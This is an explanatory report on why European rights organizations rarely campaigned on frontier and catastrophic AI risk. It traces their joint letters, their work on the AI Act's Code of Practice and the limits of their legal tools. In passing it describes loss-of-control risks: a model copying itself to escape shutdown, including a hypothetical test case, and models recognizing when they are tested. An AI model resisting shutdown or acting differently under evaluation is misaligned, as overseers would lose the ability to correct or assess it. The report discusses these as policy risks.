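# Why European rights organizations have said little about frontier and catastrophic AI risk

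## Who are the European rights organizations, and what is frontier AI risk?

European rights organizations are non-governmental groups that campaign or litigate for human rights, privacy or equality. Between 2020 and 2024, a coalition of them lobbied over the AI Act, the EU law that bans some uses of AI, regulates others as "high-risk" and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The coalition focused mainly on face recognition, predictive policing and automated decisions about work, benefits and asylum. Most of the organizations have not campaigned on frontier AI risk, the danger that the most capable AI systems could cause mass harm or escape human control, and some have openly argued against prioritizing it. Critics call this neglect, while many of the organizations say they made a reasoned choice.

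### The organizations

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is the largest network in the field. Its membership directory, *Our Network*, lists more than 50 NGOs in three tiers. Members vote on the network's affairs, affiliates are usually on their way to membership, and observers join discussions without a vote. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, is a member, as is Access Now, which works internationally. Amnesty International, the worldwide human-rights organization, is an observer and works on EU law through its European offices. Two American groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, are also members, so "European" refers more to where the network works than to where its participants come from.

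AlgorithmWatch, which has offices in Berlin and Zurich, is not listed as an EDRi member but frequently works with the network. Its *Our Approach* names three topics: automated decisions about people's lives, the effect of algorithms and chatbots on public debate, and the concentrated power behind AI along with its environmental damage. EDRi's *Who we are* covers similar topics: corporate and state power over the internet, privacy and surveillance, and fair access to technology. It describes AI as something that can worsen social, racial and environmental injustice.

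The coalition on the AI Act was much broader than the digital-rights field. In November 2021, 115 organizations signed a joint statement on the draft law. The signatories listed in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* include the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism, the LGBTI federation ILGA-Europe, the Spanish Roma foundation Fundación Secretariado Gitano and PICUM, a platform for undocumented migrants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its warnings about existential risk from AI, also signed. One signature on a statement about surveillance and legal remedies does not prove shared priorities, but it does mean that rights organizations and groups concerned with existential risk were in contact before ChatGPT existed.

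Advocates had to push to get migration onto the field's agenda. In European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice recalled that EDRi began coordinating the wider coalition in 2020, and that a working group on AI and migration grew out of it. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now remembered people in the digital-rights field claiming that "migration is not a digital rights issue". Their view did not prevail, and the working group wrote joint amendments, many of which the European Parliament included in its negotiating position. The field's agenda can therefore change fairly quickly when someone inside pushes for it. An explanation of the silence on catastrophic risk has to account for why this happened for migration but mostly not for catastrophic risk.

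Much of the groups' work is lobbying, which includes drafting amendments, writing joint letters and meeting officials. They also run public campaigns. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance, had the support of eighty organizations and a quarter of a million people by the time the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban most such uses in public, according to EDRi's *AI* pages. Some groups file complaints under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which lets people, or non-profits acting for them, complain to a national authority about the use of their personal data. Others go to court. The Spanish foundation Civio won a Supreme Court case on algorithmic transparency over BOSCO, a government program that decides who qualifies for cheaper electricity, as its director recounts in European AI & Society Fund's *About Us*. Some also carry out investigations, such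 as AlgorithmWatch's into how the Georgian government built a face-recognition system on Russian software and used it on demonstrators.

The coalition's own scorecard on the AI Act, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), lists some wins. High-risk systems must be accessible to disabled people, public authorities must register their use of such systems, and users must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Lawmakers also partly banned predictive policing, live face recognition in public, biometric categorization and emotion recognition. The scorecard devotes more space to the losses. The law exempts systems that serve only national security, lets police and migration authorities register out of public view, and does not ban face recognition on recorded footage. Companies may decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk, and public-interest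 groups got no right to bring complaints to the supervisory authorities. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, governments gave final approval in June 2026 to the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends and delays EU digital law. It postpones the high-risk rules, including some of the coalition's gains, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* had urged lawmakers to reject it. *AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), does credit civil society with stopping one proposal, which would have let companies exempt themselves from the high-risk rules without publicly registering that they had done so.

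The 2024 scorecard mentions general-purpose models only in relation to their electricity use. The coalition was grading the law against its own demands, so the scorecard is decent evidence of what it had asked for, but not of what its members thought about other issues.

### Frontier AI and three routes to catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyze images and give advice, while a system that ranks job applicants does only that. A frontier model becomes an ordinary one within a year or so, and by then more developers can build models with any dangerous abilities it had.

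Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or disruption on a mass scale. There are three main routes.

The easiest risk to picture is misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, says several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This does not show that novices can now make them, and the report adds that it is unknown how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from November, cites a consensus of biosecurity experts that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that misuse requires. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026),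 a study of the views of 272 specialists, also includes the possibility that AI helps trained people create new agents.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent running part of a power grid might misread a fault and cut off a region, including its hospitals, before the operators notice. Today's models still invent facts and write faulty code, and agents make such errors more dangerous because they act on their own and leave people less time to step in.

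Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. A model might copy itself onto computers its developer does not control and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. Several international initiatives want to treat unauthorized self-replication, deception and power-seeking as "red lines". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, but the two need different remedies because operators can still switch off an unreliable system, such as a faulty grid controller. On evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. That judgement is a year old and may be out of date. The report also found that models had become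 more likely to recognize when they were being tested, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

Existential risk is the extreme end of catastrophic risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an analysis of how people lose control of systems that include AI, uses the word "existential" only for the end of humanity, its lasting disempowerment, or a collapse too severe to recover from. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but far from existential. People on both sides of the argument conflate the two, but an organization can dismiss talk of extinction as speculation and still have good reason to care about such a pandemic, so a statement against existential risk is not necessarily a position on other catastrophic risks.

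The AI Act has its own term, systemic risk, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. (The safety report uses the same phrase for something else, the effects of wide deployment on jobs and personal autonomy.)

Present harms, by contrast, are those that AI already does to identifiable people, such as discrimination, surveillance or the wrongful denial of benefits. They overlap with frontier risk more than either camp tends to assume, because criminals already use general-purpose models for fraud, blackmail, fake sexual images and cyberattacks. The rights organizations are not the only ones to have narrowed their subject. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias, privacy and environmental damage alongside weapons and loss of control, but the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" and leaves the wider questions to others, including a UN scientific panel.

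The terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism" also come up constantly in this dispute. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers in Oxford, and global poverty was an early focus. Its donors now fund much of the work on AI catastrophe. Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so on this view even a small cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh a large benefit now. People can worry about AI catastrophe without accepting any of this, because a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a failed power grid would kill people alive today.

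### How to explain something that did not happen

It is easy to suggest why European rights organizations have said little about frontier and catastrophic AI risk, but the suggestions are hard to check because a campaign that nobody ran leaves no minutes, budget or press releases. Five explanations are in circulation, and all of them sound plausible. One is that the groups inherited legal tools that do not fit catastrophic risk. The others are that they put present victims first, that they oppose Big Tech (the handful of companies that dominate the industry) and took the warnings for marketing, that they distrust effective altruism, and that they lack money and staff.

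The rights organizations' silence on frontier AI needs explaining because they had a realistic opportunity to speak. They spent years working on a law whose final text imposes duties on the makers of the most capable models.

The remaining work is mostly comparison. If lack of money keeps groups quiet, richer groups, or groups with different funders, should behave differently. If the cause is the legal tools available to them, the same groups should start to engage once a law covers frontier risk and gives them a way to act on it. If they are waiting for victims, they should engage once incidents have victims. Comparing different groups and comparing the same group over time are separate tests, and an explanation that passes both deserves much more trust than one that is only plausible.

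The organizations' own explanations are also evidence, especially if written down at the time, but they are not enough on their own. People revise their accounts of their motives afterwards, and a group that is short of staff may prefer to attribute its silence to principle.

All five explanations treat the silence as a symptom of something else. The rival explanation is that the organizations weighed the case for catastrophic risk and were not persuaded, or thought their effort would do more good elsewhere. This is a respectable position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. For dangers that depend on future abilities, the report relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Someone could read all of this carefully and still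 decide to spend the year working on border surveillance. But the rival explanation must be tested like the others. People who have weighed a case can usually say which part of it they reject, and they should reconsider when that part changes.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited legal tools | Groups engage once a law covers frontier risk and gives them a role | They stay silent after such a law applies |
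| Concern for present victims | Groups engage once frontier incidents have victims | They pass over such incidents, or campaign freely on other harms without victims |
| Opposition to Big Tech | Groups reject warnings from company heads but listen to independent scientists | They respond the same way whoever gives the warning |
| Distrust of effective altruism | Groups engage when the warning comes from people with no ties to the movement | They stay away from the subject even then |
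| Lack of money and staff | Differently funded groups differ, and new money brings new work | Well-funded groups are as silent as poor ones |
| They weighed the case and were not persuaded | Groups publish reasons that address the evidence, and revise them as it changes | They have no argument on record, or one that never responds to new evidence |

The tests are less clear-cut in practice than in a table. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while evidence of real cyberattacks with AI was accumulating, so a group that became active afterwards might have been responding to either. One can tell from what it did next, for instance whether it used the new law or took up the cause of someone who had been hurt.

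The organizations are also not independent of one another. EDRi exists to coordinate its members, so silence from twenty of them may reflect one decision in Brussels, or one overworked policy officer, rather than twenty separate judgements. Groups outside the network therefore provide better evidence, though AlgorithmWatch is only partly separate from it, since it helped to draft the 2021 statement.

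Some of the explanations can be true together. The coalition's demands on energy use suggest that concern for present victims is not an absolute rule, since nobody can identify a person injured by a particular model's electricity consumption. It could still be a strong preference that decides what groups work on when they are short of staff. The preference would then explain why a group that had to drop something chose to drop frontier AI risk, which a lack of staff alone would not explain.

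## How far did they neglect frontier risk?

European rights organizations mostly left catastrophic risk out of their joint campaigns between 2021 and April 2026, and many publicly argued that governments were paying it too much attention. A smaller number, including some of the same organizations, spent months working on the EU's rules for the most capable models. In February 2025 ECNL signed an op-ed that called existential risk a distraction. Within eight weeks it was asking for changes to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

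Silence, refusal and engagement are evidence for different explanations, so it matters which of them a group chose. If a group has published no argument about loss of control, outsiders can't tell whether it never considered the risk or found the case for it weak.

### What the joint statements left out

Joint statements are a good place to check for neglect, because a coalition has to decide which issues are important enough for all its members to sign. Three span the period: the November 2021 statement on the draft AI Act, the November 2025 letter on the Digital Omnibus and an April 2026 letter defending the AI Act. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom, ECNL and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 signed all three. A search of the full texts for "existential", "catastrophic", "loss of control", "frontier" and "superintelligence" finds almost nothing.

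The 2021 statement, which Amnesty International published as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, contains none of the five terms. (The text gives 114 signatories, the list has 120 and AlgorithmWatch counted 115, presumably because groups kept joining.) The signatories set out nine goals. They wanted bans on emotion recognition, on AI that predicts crimes and on risk profiling that undermines the right to asylum. Anyone using a high-risk system would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand and register the use in a public database. People affected by such a system would have a right to an explanation and a remedy, and public-interest groups could file complaints. Other goals covered access for disabled people, technical standards and AI's energy use.

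The first goal listed was a "future-proof" law that would let regulators ban new practices as technology developed. The signatories were thinking ahead, but only about new threats to fundamental rights.

The silence of 2021 is weak evidence of neglect. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and its launch in November 2022 put general-purpose AI on the political agenda, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying. Even the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, signed a text that never mentions it, so the omission does not show what any single signatory cared about.

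By November 2025, ChatGPT was three years old, and the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models had applied since August. That month, 133 organizations sent the Commission a letter, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*. The only search term that appears in it is "frontier", which occurs twice, in the names of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Electronic Frontier Norway. The signatories demanded that the Commission stop reopening the GDPR, the AI Act and other core digital laws, enforce the existing ones, and give civil society a proper part in the process. On AI specifically, they worried that companies could secretly exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules, that penalties for selling dangerous systems would be delayed, and that training large models would use more personal data, energy and water.

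On 15 April 2026, 41 organizations signed *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter on EDRi's website. The letter contains none of the five terms. The signatories asked the EU institutions to reject the AI Omnibus and restore the public register of high-risk systems in full. They also wanted human-rights and equality bodies to keep the power to request documents directly from companies and public institutions, and objected to weaker rules for medical AI.

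Both letters respond to Commission proposals about data protection and high-risk systems, so readers would not expect a long passage on biological weapons. Joint letters also tend to contain only what every signatory can accept. The 2021 statement acknowledges this in a closing note, which describes the text as a "baseline agreement" and adds that some signatories held more extensive positions.

The narrow occasion does not fully explain the omission. In November 2025 the signatories also warned about dangerous chemicals in cosmetics, a consequence of other deregulation proposals, and a sentence on the most capable models would have been no further off topic. None of the three texts contains the term "general-purpose", so the omission is wider than catastrophic risk. In these large joint campaigns, the groups did not treat the most capable models as a separate subject.

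### Arguments against the priority

The groups did speak about existential risk when a government put it at the top of the agenda. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organizations and individuals sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, ARTICLE 19, Privacy International and Access Now among the signatories, along with trade-union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organization, coordinated the letter.

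In the full text on the TUC's website, the signatories complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". They added that the companies building those systems were also trying to shape the rules. They then listed people AI was already hurting, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers profiled by postcode.

They wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not claim that those risks were unreal. This is an argument about what to do first, and it is partly right. Independent audits, incident reports and regulators with access to companies' documents would help against both discrimination and loss of control. But a ban on predictive policing does nothing to stop a novice from getting a model's help with a pathogen.

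Some of the groups also issued their own statements, with different emphases. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group criticized the focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" when British authorities were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. Damini Satija, head of Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, urged the summit not to let speculation lead it (Amnesty International, 2023). ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* makes the guest list one of its main complaints, because it left very little space for the communities and workers most affected by AI. A group can object to who was invited without having a view on whether catastrophic risk is real, so signing the October letter does not always mean rejecting that risk.

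The wording hardened in February 2025, when around a hundred organizations published an op-ed in the French newspaper Le Monde, *L’appel d’une centaine d’ONG* (2025), shortly before Paris hosted another AI summit. Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (a French human-rights league), VoxPublic and Féministes contre le cyberharcèlement initiated it, according to Mental Health Europe's *Call from a hundred NGOs* (2025). In the English text, European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), the signatories wrote that "potential future existential risks posed by AI are a distraction" because the technology already harms the most vulnerable people.

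EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Bits of Freedom, ECNL, the Open Rights Group, Poland's Panoptykon Foundation and the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net all signed. They are among the most important organizations in the field, and a few had helped draft the 2021 statement. The 2023 promise that work on present harms would help address future ones had disappeared.

The sentence is a weak argument. AI already hurts people, but that does not show that attention to existential risk makes their situation worse. The signatories would need evidence that the time or money spent on existential risk would otherwise have gone to the victims, and they gave none. They also did not discuss how likely a catastrophe is. They dismissed only existential risk, so their view of other catastrophic risks is unclear.

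The rest of the op-ed suggests that the signatories cared about large harms too. They blamed Lavender, an Israeli targeting tool, for the deaths of thousands of civilians in Gaza, and wrote about the electricity demand of generative AI, disinformation by repressive regimes and the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content for less than two dollars an hour. Their concerns included mass death when it had already happened and they could name the people responsible.

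It would be unfair to judge the signatories' case only by one sentence in their Le Monde op-ed, since op-eds are short and some signatories have written more elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch returned to the subject in a 2025 paper and a 2026 article, and Bits of Freedom published its own article.

### Who worked on the Code of Practice

ECNL had already shown both suspicion of the existential-risk camp and interest in rules for frontier AI. In August 2024, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) gave rights groups and their funders ECNL's advice on enforcing the new law. It warned about organizations with longtermist views whose focus on "existential" harms drew policymakers' attention "away from existing, real-life harms". It also recommended that civil society draw up a taxonomy of the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, find out which models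 present them and push for those models to be designated.

Others had come to frontier models through concerns about corporate lobbying. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* accused the big technology companies of using their privileged access to keep "much-needed requirements" for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called, out of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory is a lobbying watchdog, not a rights organization, but it signed the November 2025 letter with the rights organizations. It argued for tighter rules on the most powerful models without relying on the risk of catastrophe.

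The drafting of the Code of Practice gave all rights groups a chance to comment on frontier risk. A developer that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the work from October 2024 in four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The consultation had received nearly 430 submissions by November, when Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) published *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Loss of control and weapons were both on the agenda and the Commission had asked for opinions, so a rights group could comment on either without starting its own campaign.

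A fair number of rights organizations accepted the invitation. ARTICLE 19 and the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group founded in the United States, were active throughout. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which signed the 2021 statement, says it sat in three of the four working groups. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, also took part. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, answered the consultation with *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), which includes a request that developers disclose whether they trained on personal data and, if so, show that they complied with the GDPR.

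Participation was hard for civil-society groups, which often had one or two people to follow the entire process. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German watchdog LobbyControl found that technology companies got dedicated workshops with the chairs, while everyone else submitted questions in advance through a polling tool and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Civil-society groups received their own workshop only after the March 2025 draft, and Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said the organizers then told them to expect only minor changes. The watchdogs also complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, alleging that the consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

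Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), however, reports that some in civil society applauded how inclusive the process was and said the real barriers were the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge it required. Whatever the cause, the number of general feedback forms held by the Commission fell from about 354 on the first draft to 229 on the second and 158 on the third, according to a researcher's request for documents on AsktheEU. These totals include companies and academics, so they do not show how many rights groups dropped out.

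### How the Code ranked rights against weapons and loss of control

The rights groups' main dispute was over which risks a developer must always assess. The third draft, from March 2025, listed four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) explained that all other risks were on an optional list. That list included risks to privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The third draft also made assessing large-scale illegal discrimination optional, though the previous draft had required it. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for that change in identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

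Accounts differ on when the drafters began to rank risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary aide, date the two lists to the first draft, while Corporate Europe Observatory dates them to the second. Both say the March draft made the gap between the lists much wider. It required a developer to address an optional risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

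The drafters seem to have reasoned that a frontier model may help someone develop a pathogen in ways that weaker models cannot, so this risk comes from its advanced abilities. Weak models discriminate too, so discrimination would have looked like a problem for other rules. The chairs also wrote in the first draft that measures should be stricter for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm". On that principle, loss of control can warrant stricter measures than discrimination, although it is much less certain.

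CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025) rebuts the reasoning. Under the AI Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A biased model that thousands of companies build into their products can do more widespread damage than any single recruitment tool could. The act also lists discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk.

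CDT then reviewed the other laws that were supposed to cover rights and found a gap in each. An application built on a frontier model may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of rights, and how the GDPR applies to AI models was still under discussion. CDT also disputed the drafters' premise, citing research in which larger models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that result holds more widely, some discrimination does get worse as models become more capable.

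This is a strong legal argument, and the politicians who had negotiated the law agreed with it. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they insisted to the responsible commissioner that developers must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Spanish presidency of the Council (De La Feld, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, 2025).

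A few days later sixteen organizations and individuals made the same complaint in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). ARTICLE 19, ECNL, the children's-rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the campaign network Avaaz signed it, and so did two AI governance think tanks, The Future Society and Pour Demain. They asked the Commission to add fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the list of systemic risks. They also complained that outside assessors would examine only the risks that developers had picked. The letter mentions loss of control once, as an example of a risk already on the compulsory list.

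The signatories did not ask the drafters to remove loss of control or weapons from that list, or to require tougher tests of either. CDT's analysis never names any of the four compulsory risks, but it praises the requirements that the draft attached to them. Developers would have to define a level of risk they consider unacceptable, have a procedure for withholding a dangerous model and get an independent assessment before release. CDT called the independent assessment a "welcome additional layer of scrutiny" and wanted to extend all of these requirements to rights. People who worry mainly about catastrophe would also want to keep them, so the two groups had common ground even though CDT never mentioned catastrophe.

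Other contributions came closer to the wider subject. In its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), the Dutch organization ALLAI suggested adding "loss of human agency and autonomy" to the systemic risks, along with environmental damage, worker displacement and AI companies becoming too big to fail. It also asked for a method of forecasting new risks. In its comments on the first draft, CAIDP wanted "fundamental rights violations at scale" on the list and a risk assessment before the release of every general-purpose model, which would cover many more models than those at the frontier.

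The groups and the drafters disagreed mainly about whether to rank risks by severity or certainty. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues stressed that rights violations are "not theoretical or long-term existential risks" and are happening today. The drafters gave more weight to severity, but not consistently, since the March draft also left major accidents and failures of critical infrastructure optional. The signatories of the March letter quoted the AI Act's references to public health and safety, but the additions they asked for were about rights and abusive images. They could have used the letter to ally with catastrophe-minded groups over accidents, but did not.

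Reporters Without Borders left the AI Code of Practice negotiations on 2 April 2025, citing a lack of safeguards for the right to information and the excessive influence of industry. "We have not been heard," said its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, according to De La Feld. The organization had wanted protection against deepfakes and mass disinformation, as Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* also records. Other groups disliked the process just as much but stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let the Commission "rubber stamp" the text, but that if civil society left, even the bare minimum might be dropped.

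Those who stayed got part of what they wanted. The final Code of July 2025 keeps the four compulsory risks and also expects developers to identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Benifei said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, called the result "more balanced" but still thought the drafters had put industry ahead of civil society.

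MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) reports that a coalition of civil-society groups and academics asked for more public transparency in the Code shortly before its publication, especially about the documents in which developers explain how they manage risk. These documents cover weapons and loss of control as well as rights, and outsiders need them to check a company's safety claims, whichever of these risks concerns them most.

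### How much of the near-absence survives

The counts below come from the same word search, run on the texts in which the groups argued against the priority or worked on the Code. They cover the main text of each, without footnotes or signatories' names.

| Text | Signatories | "existential" | "catastrophic" | "loss of control" | "frontier" | "superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act statement, November 2021 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
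| UK summit letter, October 2023 | More than 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Le Monde op-ed, February 2025 | About 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code of Practice letter, March 2025 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digital Omnibus letter, November 2025 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Act letter, April 2026 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for five terms in six joint texts spanning more than four years found five hits. Three are in passages that object to the attention existential risk receives, and the other two are in a letter arguing that rights deserve the same treatment as the risks already on the list. The signatories never ask anyone to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. "Near-absence" accurately describes catastrophic risk as a campaign demand in these texts and, if anything, slightly overstates its presence.

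It is wrong to say that European rights organizations neglected frontier AI. Several, though not many, read successive drafts of the rules for the most capable models, argued over the definition of systemic risk and supported independent testing before release. The Omnibus letter had more than eight times as many signatories as the Code letter, though a large campaign letter is much easier to sign than a detailed one about a technical document. EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom did not sign the Code letter. They may still have taken part in the drafting, but this was hard to check even from inside the process. The European Writers' Council, which took part, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one.

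Two international appeals from 2025 offer a more direct test than any EU law. One calls for "red lines" that AI must never cross, and the other for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. A European rights group that signed either appeal would clearly be engaging with loss of control. A missing signature would prove less, because groups also turn down appeals over who organizes them, or are never asked to sign. The groups already knew the phrase "red lines", since the 2021 statement links to an earlier civil-society call for AI "red lines" in a passage about banning social scoring.

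"Neglect" is also a poor word if it suggests that the groups had not noticed the issue. By October 2023 at the latest, Amnesty International, Access Now and ARTICLE 19 knew about the warnings and had signed an objection to the attention those warnings were getting. The groups that worked on the Code had seen weapons and loss of control listed in the drafts. That leaves unexplained why, in their joint letter, they asked for rights to be added to the list but added nothing about the dangers already on it.

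## Do the legal tools they inherited leave catastrophic risk out?

European law makes it very hard to sue over an AI catastrophe that has not happened, but anyone can campaign about one without a victim or a judge. The legal tools that rights organizations inherited are therefore a good explanation for the lack of lawsuits about loss of control, but a weaker one for letters and amendments that leave the subject out.

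### How a data complaint and a surveillance case work

Two kinds of legal work are typical of the field: complaints about personal data and court cases about surveillance.

Suppose a bank in Vienna refuses a woman a loan because a credit-scoring company gave her a low score. She requests a copy of her data under the GDPR and finds somebody else's unpaid debt in her file. She can complain to the Austrian data-protection authority because she is an identifiable person, the file is her personal data, and the company has breached its duty to keep that data accurate. Complaining is free, and a non-profit can do it for her. The authority must look into the complaint and tell her the outcome. It can order the company to correct the file and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the authority rejects her complaint, or she hears nothing for three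 months, she can go to court.

This procedure suits a small organization. It needs only one person with a well-documented case, the authority investigates, and an order about her score may force the company to change how it scores everyone else.

A surveillance case is usually against a state and often ends at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty separate from EU law. The judges first decide whether the state has interfered with a right, such as the right to private life. If it has, the state must justify the interference. *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, Council of Europe guidance on AI, explains that the interference must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. "Necessary" means that it meets a pressing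 social need, is proportionate and uses the least restrictive means. Suppose a government stores every resident's phone records for two years to catch burglars. Catching burglars is a legitimate aim, but the judges would ask why the police needed more than the records of suspects.

### Where a loss-of-control case fails

Suppose a company in California is about to release a model that copied itself to another server in a laboratory test after testers told it they would shut it down. A rights organization in Brussels wants to stop the release.

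| Step | Credit-score complaint | Surveillance case | Loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | The woman the bank refused | People whose calls the state may intercept | Everyone, but nobody in particular yet |
| What brings it under the law? | Her personal data | Her private communications | No personal data is involved in the danger itself |
| Which duty is at stake? | To keep data accurate | To interfere only where necessary and proportionate | None in the GDPR; perhaps a state's duty to protect life |
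| Who is the opponent? | A company serving people in the EU | The state that runs the surveillance | A developer abroad, or a state that failed to regulate it |
| How certain is the harm? | It has happened | The surveillance powers exist | Experts disagree about the probability |
| What is the remedy? | A corrected file, perhaps a fine | A ruling that the state broke the Convention | Stopping a release before anyone is hurt |

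A GDPR complaint that a model is hard to shut down would fail because that problem doesn't involve personal data. The organization could complain about the personal data the company used for training, and might even delay the release, but the authority would rule only on the data. The company could then fix the data problem and release a model that is just as hard to shut down.

The GDPR can apply to a developer based abroad, because it also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A developer's location is a serious obstacle at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where only states that have joined the Convention can be defendants, and the United States has not. Suing another European country rarely works either. In 2024 the court turned away six young Portuguese people who had sued Portugal and 32 other countries over climate change. According to the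 court's guide to environmental cases, the judges accepted that emissions in one country can hurt people in another, but refused to extend the other countries' responsibility on that ground. A Belgian who fears an AI laboratory in London would probably have to sue Belgium, which has no control over the laboratory.

The hardest problem is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain. The Strasbourg court hears complaints from people who have not yet been harmed, but they normally have to show that harm to them personally is probable. In 1999 it rejected a complaint about a planned steelworks in Luxembourg because the applicants had pointed only to the general pollution risks of such plants. An applicant worried about AI could offer little more than a similar claim about general risk. Even *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025), in which three law professors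 argue that states must act, acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

A competent lawyer in 2023 could have concluded from all this that there was no case to bring, and gone back to working on face recognition. That would explain the organizations' silence without any appeal to ideology.

### What courts have done about future and mass danger

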